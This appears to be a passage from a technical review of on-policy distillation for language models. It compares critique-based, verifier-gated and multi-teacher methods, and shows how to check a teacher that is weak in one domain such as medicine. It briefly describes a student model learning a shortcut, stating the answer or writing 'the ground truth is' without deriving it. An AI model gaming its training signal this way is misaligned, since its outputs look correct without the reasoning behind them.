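CriticOPD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average over three training runs from 50.08% to 54.65%, and the smaller student's from 34.80% to 38.86%. In a single run with OLMo-3 models, it improved the score by 2.5 points. The best competing method, in which the teacher briefly takes over the writing when the student seems to need it, reached 53.68% with the larger Qwen3 student, about one point below CriticOPD. The teacher scored 68.16%.

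### How much the critique contributes

The researchers then changed parts of the method, using one training run for each variant:

| Variant | Average |
|---|---|
| CriticOPD | 54.57% |
| Critique without the correct answer | 53.72% |
| Critique without the answer, and the teacher writes the new ending | 53.06% |
| Critique without the answer, and the teacher scores without seeing it | 52.53% |
| Only a general message that the solution contains errors | 53.11% |
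| Only the correct answer | 48.67% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 50.18% |

Giving the student only the answer worked less well than standard on-policy distillation. The researchers suggest that this student learns to state the answer without deriving it, much as the rare-disease student learned to write "the ground truth is".

The general message, which told the student to check its reasoning and start again without saying what was wrong, produced two-thirds of the gain over standard distillation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising a second try after a mistake. This variant still used the critique a little, because the teacher's list of errors determined where the new ending began.

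CriticOPD also taught the student to write much longer answers, averaging 10,200 tokens compared with 5,300 for standard distillation. A developer who needs short answers would therefore gain little or nothing from it. If answers longer than about 16,000 tokens count as wrong, CriticOPD scores 50.32% and standard distillation 49.99%, and at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens CriticOPD does worse. Length explains only part of CriticOPD's advantage at the full limit of 32,000 tokens, because variants with answers of similar length scored about two points lower.

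The student became slightly better at recovering from mistakes. When it continued incorrect attempts at problems from outside the training data, it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than the student trained with standard distillation. The two students did equally well when continuing correct attempts.

### What the reference answers do

CriticOPD uses the correct answer to decide which attempts need a critique, to help the teacher find the errors, and as the last line of the feedback. The variant "without the correct answer" dropped only the third use. Its loss of 0.85 points therefore doesn't show how the method would perform on tasks without reference answers, and none of the experiments trained a student without them.

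Showing the teacher the correct answer also makes one of the paper's results look stronger than it is. Three-quarters of the way through the discarded endings, the teacher's accuracy was 0.14. At the same point in the new endings it was 0.67, but there the teacher could see the critique, which ends with that answer. The student's accuracy without the critique is a better sign of progress, and it rose from 0.03 to 0.16.

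Without an answer key, the teacher would have to judge every attempt itself. The errors it listed were mostly real when the attempt was known to be wrong, but the researchers did not test how often it would report errors in correct attempts. A teacher with the wrong conversion for cubic metres would accept "300 litres" and might mark the correct answer, "3,000", as wrong. The answer key flags "300 litres" as wrong, which prompts the teacher to check again. CriticOPD therefore reduces the dependence on the teacher by adding a verifier.

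### Training the teacher to continue other people's work

A developer can also train the teacher before distillation. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, took partial solutions from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B student and had the teacher, again Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, finish them. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained a second copy of the teacher in the same way, but on whole problems. The table shows the teachers' average accuracy on eight benchmarks and the accuracy of students that learned from each teacher by standard on-policy distillation.

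| Teacher | From the beginning | From the student's partial solutions | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% |
| Trained on partial solutions | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% |

Training on whole problems made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving them, but it hardly improved the teacher's continuations and did not help its student. Training on partial solutions produced the best student, even though that teacher was not the best solver. But the differences between students are small. Most of the paper's headline gain of 8.28 points comes from another change, which lets the teacher write short passages of the student's attempts. That change added 5.4 to 6.4 points with each of the three teachers.

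*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same preparation and found larger effects. Its Qwen3-4B teacher solved 60.99% of problems from the beginning, but only 28.91% when it had to continue from the first half of an attempt by an untrained base model. Preparation raised the second figure to 49.88% but lowered accuracy from the beginning by 6.6 points. The student's average score rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. With two other pairs of models, preparing the teacher added 3.0 and 0.8 points.

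It isn't clear why the original teacher lost 32 points in one study and only 4 in the other. Ma and colleagues used a different student and averaged over several depths, from 20% to 80% of an attempt. Both studies mixed correct and incorrect attempts, so neither average can be compared with the fall from 0.82 to 0.29, which covers only incorrect attempts at problems the teacher can usually solve. Developers would have to measure recoverability for their own teacher and student.

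### Agents that could finish but delay

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that failed recovery is not the main problem in agent tasks. In three simulated environments, for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, each with a turn limit, they looked for late points where a 4-billion-parameter student disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher. They then had the teacher take over from each one eight times.

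| Environment | Student finished | Teacher finished after taking over | Lost episodes that at least one of eight takeovers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Shopping | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Science | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher could therefore finish some tasks that the student had lost. But its token probabilities only weakly penalized the student for hesitating or searching again, and students trained on them often ran out of turns. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, the probability it gave to the student's hedging and searching words fell by 6% to 17%, compared with 4% to 5% for the rest of the student's reasoning.

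They attribute this to scoring one token at a time. Another search seems reasonable at any single turn, and the teacher's scores don't account for the episode ending before the task is done.

But the teacher's takeovers and its scores come from the same probabilities. A student that matched those probabilities exactly would finish as often as the teacher, so the teacher can't be a better actor than its scores show. A simpler explanation is that the teacher often delays too. Acting alone, it ran out of turns in 40% of household episodes, 57% of shopping episodes and 36% of science episodes, compared with 34%, 56% and 32% for its student. The gap that Zhao and Yu describe is partly the difference between the teacher's typical behaviour and its best attempt out of eight.

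Their remedy fits this explanation. They choose the shortest takeover that passes a check, show it to the teacher, and record how the teacher then scores the rest of the student's episode. They train a copy of the teacher to give those scores without seeing the takeover, then use this copy to guide ordinary on-policy distillation. The student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on household tasks (the original teacher scored 63.1%), from 34.6% to 55.9% on shopping (teacher 33.5%) and from 34.6% to 47.8% on science (teacher 32.0%). Simply fine-tuning the teacher on the selected takeovers gave about half to two-thirds of these gains.

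Without the task's true reward, checking for agreement among the takeovers or using a judge model was enough to beat standard distillation in all three environments. Both checks can favour a consistent mistake, so this result depends on the teacher being right often enough in these tasks.

### How far the explanations agree

The studies seem to disagree about whether a teacher can recover because they use different comparisons. CriticOPD compared the teacher with its own accuracy from the beginning of the problem and found a large loss. Zhao and Yu compared it with the student and found an advantage. Both findings can be true, and both held in the mathematics experiment, where the teacher did worse than it had from the beginning but its 0.29 was still better than the student's 0.10. In the household tasks, the teacher finished 44% of episodes after taking over and 63% when it started by itself.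 This is also consistent with a loss, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different and less time remained after a takeover.

They also agree that the probabilities a teacher assigns to a student's text may not be the best guidance the teacher can give. Its guidance improved when it was given a critique or a successful ending, and when it was trained on partial solutions.

The main disagreement is about what the teacher gets wrong. In mathematics, the teacher tends to accept a false statement and reason from it. In the agent tasks, it tolerates wasted turns, which may contain no false statements. A critique that lists errors might miss wasted turns, while a finished example could reveal both kinds of problem. An agent also receives new observations after each action, which may help it notice that something has gone wrong, whereas a mathematics solution contains only what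 the student wrote.

### Choosing which attempts to train on

If the teacher is least reliable on incorrect attempts, it might make sense to train on less of each one. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found the same drop in recoverability over the course of incorrect attempts. Its method trains the student on the whole attempt when the student succeeds, but only on the first part when the student fails.

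Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested the opposite extreme by training only on 904 problems that a capable student often failed. All eight configurations they counted scored lower than the untrained student, even though the training loss kept falling. They report p = 0.0078, but that value assumes the eight results are independent. Five used the same 30-problem test and the same baseline student, whose score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across repeated runs of the test. One of the other three used no teacher. The results justify caution about training only on failures, but not a much stronger conclusion.

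*Reward-aligned distillation* uses a verifier to find attempts where the teacher's guidance conflicts with the result. Gan, Li and colleagues (*When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, 2026) average log p(a) − log π(a) over all the tokens in an attempt. They keep a correct attempt if this average is at least zero and an incorrect one if it is at most zero. This filtering raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.34% to 49.43%, with almost no extra computation.

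The reason for the gain is less clear than the name suggests. As with the "learnability" score in the previous section, the expected average is negative for text the student samples itself, and it was negative for 94% of attempts. The filter dropped 49% of all attempts, and incorrect attempts with a positive average can account for at most 6 of those 49 percentage points. So at least seven-eighths of the dropped attempts were *correct*, and the student trained mostly on its failures. Training only on the supposedly misleading attempts still raised the student from 26.30% to 43.41%, so most of the teacher's guidance on them can't have been harmful.

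*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a correction the teacher rates highly can also be useless to a student that can't finish the solution from there. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, therefore estimate how the teacher's guidance on each token would change the student's rate of correct answers. They take a temporary training step, check the updated student's answers with a verifier, and work out which tokens' guidance would raise that rate. Then they undo the step and train again with new weights on the guidance, which can be negative. With the same number of student attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 6.5 points higher than with the best competing method. One version starts every weight at zero, so the teacher's guidance is used only to the extent that the estimated reward supports it. This version learned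 more slowly than one that started at full weight, but could produce a better student.

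## What can be checked and changed when a teacher is unreliable in one domain?

A developer who suspects that a teacher is weak in one domain needs to know how weak it is and whether the student is likely to learn its mistakes. Four checks can help, but each misses something. The examples use an invented teacher that is good at mathematics and poor at medicine.

### Scoring each domain separately

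A teacher's high overall score can hide poor accuracy in one domain. Suppose the teacher answers 2,000 test questions and gets 1,830 right, or 91.5%. If 1,800 of the questions are mathematics, where it scores 95%, then it gets only 120 of the 200 medical questions right, or 60%.

Two hundred questions are enough to establish the problem. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

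so the teacher's true accuracy in medicine is probably between 53% and 67%. Halving the margin would take 800 questions.

The medical average can hide a weakness, just as the overall average did. If 20 of the medical questions are about drug doses and the teacher gets 4 of them right, its accuracy on doses could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Any accuracy in that range is clearly bad, but a developer who splits the results into 30 small categories will find some that look bad by chance, so any category that looks bad needs a second test with new questions.

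This check depends on a correct answer key and counts lucky guesses as successes. It tests only answers that the teacher writes from the beginning, so it doesn't measure recoverability.

### Asking the same question again

A score of 60% doesn't show whether the teacher's errors are systematic or unstable. To find out, the developer asks the teacher each medical question ten times. Suppose that for 30 of the 80 questions it first got wrong, its answers vary and the correct one is the most common. For the other 50, it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Using the most common answer to each question could then raise its score from 120 correct answers to at most 150, but those 50 errors would remain.

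Without an answer key, the 50 consistent errors would look just like correct answers.

A teacher's confidence in its answers has a similar limit. In *Verify Before You Distill*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 mathematics problems and 2,400 code problems, then measured how well confidence separated the problems the teacher solved at least 70% of the time from the rest. When they compared pairs with one problem from each group, the teacher was more confident on the problem it solved more often in 73% of the mathematics pairs but only 51% of the code pairs, about the same as chance.

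They also report that when the teacher failed a code problem more than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong in 84% of cases. That figure is less informative than it looks, because one of the teacher's answers chosen at random would usually be wrong on such a problem too.

### Checking which answers the teacher favours

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores for the student's answers matter more than the teacher's own answers. The third check therefore compares the teacher's scores for a correct and an incorrect student answer to the same question.

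*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 student answers per question. The table gives the share of questions on which the teacher favoured the wrong answer. If a teacher's preferences were unrelated to correctness, that share would be about 50%.

| Student and teacher (parameters) | Mathematics, two sets | Common sense | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) |
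|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 and 12 billion | 22.8%, 27.0% | 39.2% | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 billion | 21.7%, 26.4% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 billion | 36.3%, 39.0% | 36.7% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 14 billion | 35.5%, 38.6% | 33.6% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 32 billion | 34.7%, 37.9% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 65.6% |

Larger teachers were only slightly better in most columns, and on SuperGPQA the larger Qwen3 teachers were worse. The two model families also differ a lot, so a developer can't assume that a result for one teacher holds for another.

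"Favoured" has a particular meaning here. Zhan and colleagues describe the teacher as giving the wrong answer a higher likelihood, but they measured the teacher's probability relative to the student's. Suppose these are the log-probabilities of two complete answers:

| | Student | Teacher | Teacher minus student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −30 | −31 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −40 | −38 | +2 |

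The teacher assigns the correct answer a much higher probability, but this pair still counts against it. This scoring is right for on-policy distillation because the last column is its training signal. For offline distillation, the teacher's ordinary accuracy is more relevant.

The measure adds up differences over all the tokens in an answer, and on average the total gets more negative as the student's answer gets longer. If wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, the percentages make the teachers look better than they are.

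The check needs a verifier and questions that the student gets right only some of the time. It can't show which part of an answer the teacher misjudged.

### Comparing mistakes after training

The last step is to test the student for inherited errors. The 50 consistent medical errors suit this test because each has one definite wrong answer. Suppose the student repeats the teacher's wrong answer on 30 of them (60%), while a baseline of the same size that trained without this teacher gives the same wrong answer on 18 (36%). The 24-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so it is probably real.

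Some wrong answers are common for reasons other than the teacher's influence, such as a misconception in both models' earlier training data, so without the baseline, all 30 errors would seem to come from the teacher. The check can't detect an error that the teacher reinforced if the baseline also makes it. The developer also has to pay for a training run before doing the check, although a small pilot run could give an early indication.

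### Why agreement is a poor substitute

Measuring the student's accuracy requires an answer key. How closely the student matches the teacher is not a substitute, because a student that agrees with this teacher on every medical question has copied all 80 of its mistakes.

Some training methods rely on agreement less obviously. TrOPD, for example, uses the teacher's ordinary guidance at tokens where the two models' predictions are reasonably compatible, and treats other tokens differently. Song and Zheng point out that the method's "trust region" measures agreement, not whether the teacher is correct. In the *Verify Before You Distill* experiments, TrOPD did well on average but lowered a 35-billion-parameter student's score on one programming benchmark from 60.0% to 57.8%.

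A second model is a better judge only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also gets 120 of the 200 four-option medical questions right. If the two models' errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 83 questions and be right on 72 of those, or 87%. But suppose they learned from similar sources, and are both right on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 50. They then agree on 150 questions but are right on only 67% of those, slightly better than the 60% each model gets alone. Specialist teachers that started as copies of one base model are especially likely to share errors.

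### Using labelled examples to correct the student

If the developer has labelled examples, the teacher can predict the student's errors instead of supplying answers. Yamamoto and Wainwright call this *residual-as-teacher*, where a residual is the difference between a prediction and the correct value. The labels may come from one setting, such as a large hospital, while the student has to work in another where only the inputs are available. For a numerical prediction, the procedure is:

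1. The student makes predictions for the labelled examples, and the developer calculates its errors.
2. The teacher trains on these errors, learning to predict them from the inputs.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
4. The developer subtracts some or all of each estimated error from the student's prediction and trains the student on the corrected values.
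5. These steps repeat until the student stops changing.

Consider patients who stay in hospital for 8 days, and a teacher that always predicts half of the value it should because its training penalises large predictions. A student that copies this teacher learns to predict 4 days, however much data it gets. With residual-as-teacher, a student that starts at zero improves like this:

| Round | Student's prediction | True error | Teacher's estimate of the error |
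|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | −0.5 |

The teacher is as biased as before, but its mistake is half the size of the error it is estimating, so the mistake shrinks to zero as the error does. The method does not help with errors the teacher can't detect. If the teacher ignores the patient's age, it will estimate every age-related error as zero, and the student will keep those errors.

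Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the two approaches can differ fundamentally. In their theorem, the teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression, a way of fitting flexible curves with a penalty on large functions. The teacher's penalty is fixed, which biases it, while the student's is adjustable. There are n labelled examples with noise variance σ², and R limits the size of the true function. The theorem constructs problems in which, once n is large enough, the worst-case mean squared errors satisfy

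Direct matching: error ≥ c₁R²

Residual-as-teacher: error ≤ c₀R² [σ² / (nR²)]^(2β/(2α+1))

Here c₀ and c₁ are positive constants, and the exponents α and β describe how much fine detail the inputs in the old and new settings reveal about the function. The first bound doesn't contain n, so more data can't bring the error below it, even if the developer knows the true function when choosing the student's penalty. When α = β = 1, the power in the second bound is 2/3, so a thousand times as many labels make the bound a hundred times smaller. No method using the same data can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

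The theorem shows only that direct matching fails in certain constructed problems. It also doesn't show that the developer needs the teacher, because training the student directly on enough labels might work equally well.

The test on real images used ImageNette, photographs in ten easily distinguished categories. The labelled images were clean, and the student had to classify pixelated or blurred ones. The two teachers were small networks, deliberately made too narrow to represent the images well. Direct matching gave a slightly lower loss when the distortion was mild, but residual-as-teacher did better when it was severe. Residual-as-teacher helped with both teachers on pixelated images, but mainly with the more biased teacher on blurred ones. Each comparison covered 100 random splits of the data, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

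This method suits tasks such as predicting a risk or choosing a category. It would be much harder to use on a language model because the teacher has to be retrained in every round, and Yamamoto and Wainwright did not test it on text. A developer with labelled medical answers would probably find it easier to add them to the student's training data, with enough weight to outweigh the teacher's answers.

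### Using a verifier to switch the teacher off

With a verifier, a developer can decide for each problem whether to use the teacher. The method in *Verify Before You Distill* does this during on-policy distillation:

1. The student writes four answers to a problem, while the teacher writes three of its own.
2. The verifier checks all seven.
3. If at least two of the teacher's answers are correct, the student trains on the teacher's token probabilities as usual.
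4. Otherwise, the student ignores the teacher and learns from the verifier by reinforcement learning. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average of the student's four, and less likely if it is below.

If one of the student's four answers is correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a signal of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every signal is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem.

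Three answers give only a rough estimate of reliability. A teacher that solves a problem with probability R passes the gate with probability

3R² − 2R³

which is 97% for R = 0.9 and 3% for R = 0.1. In between, the gate makes many mistakes. It accepts a teacher with R = 0.4 about 35% of the time and rejects one with R = 0.6 equally often. But unlike a vote, it can catch a consistent error, because the verifier rejects the same wrong answer three times.

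The researchers trained separate students for mathematics, code and following instructions. Each teacher was a copy of the student's base model that had received further training in one of these domains. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks:

| | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
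| TrOPD | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| With the gate | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| Teachers | 57.6 | 64.9 |

The gate beat standard distillation in every domain at both sizes, but it was only 0.2 and 0.9 points ahead of TrOPD. Its clearest success was on the programming benchmark where TrOPD had made the larger student worse. The gate raised that student's score from 60.0% to 64.0%, while standard distillation raised it to 60.2%.

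Part of the gain comes from withholding the teacher and part from the reinforcement learning that replaces it. In mathematics, the smaller student averaged 62.2% with standard distillation, 63.5% when it skipped the rejected problems, and 64.7% when it used reinforcement learning with the verifier on them. The larger student averaged 71.6%, 71.7% and 72.3%, so skipping alone made almost no difference. When one student trained in all three domains at once, skipping worked slightly better than reinforcement learning at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger size. These differences are small enough that repeating the training runs might change the ranking.

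The gate's threshold also has to be moderate. In a test with five teacher answers, requiring three to be correct worked best, and requiring all five lowered one mathematics score below that of standard distillation. Generating the extra answers adds little time because the teacher's processors are otherwise mostly idle. In one large run, each training step took 5.9% longer.

Since the gate tests only fresh answers, it can admit a teacher that solves a problem easily but makes errors when continuing from the student's mistakes. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) decides separately for each student attempt, using the teacher's guidance only when it agrees with the verifier. In the comparison above, this method beat standard distillation at the smaller size (56.3) but not at the larger one (62.1).

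Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, replace the switch with a dial. For each problem, they calculate the correlation c between the verifier's verdicts on the student's answers and the teacher's preference for those answers over a reference model. With p for the teacher's probabilities and r for the reference's, the training target is

log π = (1 + λc) log p − λc log r + constant

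where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. This is the extrapolation method described earlier, except that the verifier now sets the direction. Take the case where the correct token has a probability of 0.30 under the reference and 0.10 under the teacher. With λ = 1, the target is 0.10 at c = 0, rises to 0.18 at c = −0.5, and returns to 0.30 at c = −1. A bad teacher therefore loses its influence, and a larger λ would push the student in the opposite direction from the teacher.

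Shi and colleagues report consistent gains over standard distillation on eight mathematics benchmarks. However, the correlation between a teacher's preferences and correctness is noisy when it is based on only a few answers. With eight answers, it will often be 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, even if the two are unrelated.

### When the student never succeeds

Reinforcement learning can't start on a problem if all the student's attempts fail. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the teacher write part of some attempts. For each problem, the student makes six attempts alone. In two more, the student writes 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to several thousand tokens, and the student finishes. The verifier scores all eight attempts, and reinforcement learning trains the student on the scores. A KL loss also trains the student to imitate the teacher's passages.

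They tested this on three kinds of logic puzzle that a 1.7-billion-parameter student could almost never solve, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher:

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.05% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with teacher guidance on the student's own attempts | 41.7% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| PIVOT | 72.9% | 25.4% | 8.4% |

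On hard mathematics problems, where the student sometimes succeeded without help, PIVOT's advantage was much smaller. PIVOT reached 23.1%, compared with 20.7% for reinforcement learning alone and 22.1% for the best competing method.

The student needs both the teacher's passages and a training loss on them. It solved 0.14% of the Survo puzzles when it only had to continue from teacher openings that led to correct solutions, and 59% when it was also trained to imitate the teacher's openings. Letting the student start also helped, probably because the teacher could then respond to the student's own reasoning.

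PIVOT is risky with an unreliable teacher, however, because the student imitates the teacher's passage whether or not the attempt ends in a correct answer. If all eight attempts fail, including the two assisted ones, the rewards are equal and the imitation loss is the only signal from the teacher or verifier. The weight on that loss shrinks to zero over training, but by then the student may have learned the mistake. Dropping the loss on failed attempts would be an obvious safeguard, though Yang and colleagues don't test it. The teacher's quality matters, since in one comparison a 30-billion-parameter teacher raised the Minesweeper score from 19% to 40%.

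### Assigning teachers by domain

A developer may be able to find another teacher for the weak domain. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) distinguishes between sending each question to one specialist teacher and combining the guidance of several teachers on the same answer. *MOPD* describes the first approach, with specialists like those in the pipelines mentioned earlier.

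Even when every question goes to the right specialist teacher, a student taught by several teachers can do worse than separate students taught by one each. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter student three teachers, for mathematics, code and following instructions, and used the correct domain label for every question. The student averaged 28.1%, compared with 31.6% for three separate students that each learned from one teacher. The gap was largest in following instructions, at 6.2 points.

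The main cause was the length of the answers. Instruction questions made up 20.3% of the prompts, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens in the training signal. Medical questions could have the same problem. If half the questions are medical, with 50-token answers, and half are mathematical, with 5,000-token solutions, the medical teacher supplies about 1% of the tokens in the training signal.

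Gao and colleagues gave short answers more weight, shifted training towards the domains where the student was still furthest from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities more often. Together these changes raised the single student's average to 31.2%. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) instead rescales each teacher's signal according to how widely it varies.

An imbalance can also come from a single token. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a student with one teacher for calling software tools and another for answering directly. Although each example went to the right teacher, the student called a tool in 14.2% of cases where it should have answered directly. A model trained without distillation on a mixture of both kinds of example did so in 4.9%.

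To save bandwidth, each teacher sent only the probabilities of its 32 most likely tokens. For the direct-answer teacher, these tokens covered 99.99% of the probability, but the token that starts a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of prompts. The loss ignored tokens outside the list, so on the remaining prompts this teacher could not lower the student's probability of starting a tool call. The other teacher always had that token at the top of its list and pushed the probability up. An earlier version of the paper called this a "behavior leverage imbalance", because one token determines everything that follows.

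Restoring the missing probability at the first token hardly helped, because the student started its tool calls later in the answer instead. Restoring it at every position cut unnecessary calls to 3.7%, but it also reduced the share of necessary calls the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%. A developer therefore has to test for both unnecessary and missed calls after changing the balance between teachers.

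A specialist chosen by domain label can still be wrong about a particular question. The gate from *Verify Before You Distill* also works with several teachers, and it raised the average score of a student trained in three domains by about one point at both sizes. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) uses a verifier to decide which specialist, if any, may guide the student on each part of an answer.

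### Choosing what to do about medicine

The developer with the mathematics teacher can now decide how to handle each kind of question. In mathematics the teacher is right 95% of the time, so ordinary distillation is reasonable. For medicine, suppose the developer has 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key and 3,000 open requests for advice that have no answer key.

A gate suits the exam questions because it will catch most of the teacher's consistent errors, and the student can learn from the answer key instead. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, a teacher that guesses at random will get at least two of three answers right 16% of the time, and the student's own lucky guesses will also earn rewards. Asking for the answer in words, without showing the options, would reduce both problems if the verifier can still check it.

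The teacher got only 4 of 20 dose questions right, so the gate will reject the teacher on most of them. If the student sometimes finds the right dose, reinforcement learning may be enough. If it never does, PIVOT is a poor choice because it would train the student to imitate a teacher that is usually wrong. A specialist medical model might help, but the developer should first test it on the same questions and check whether it repeats the first teacher's 50 consistent errors. If it does, the developer needs worked answers from pharmacists.

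The 3,000 open requests have no verifier, and the exam results give little reason to trust the teacher. The developer can pay doctors to write answers or leave these requests out of distillation, in which case the student relies on what it learned before. If the budget covers only 300 answers, it makes sense to start with topics where the exam revealed consistent errors and where a mistake could hurt someone. Leaving the rest out doesn't make the student safe for medical advice, because it will still answer medical questions unless the developer trains it to decline them. Training on mathematics may also have changed its medical answers.

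After training, the developer can repeat the comparison on the 50 consistent errors, as long as none of those questions were in the training data. If the student gives the teacher's wrong answers no more often than the baseline does, there is little sign that it inherited the errors, although a test of 50 questions could miss a difference of 10 percentage points. If the student still repeats the teacher's mistakes about doses, the gate may be letting too many of them through, or the student may be learning them from mathematics problems that involve doses and that the developer put in the wrong domain.
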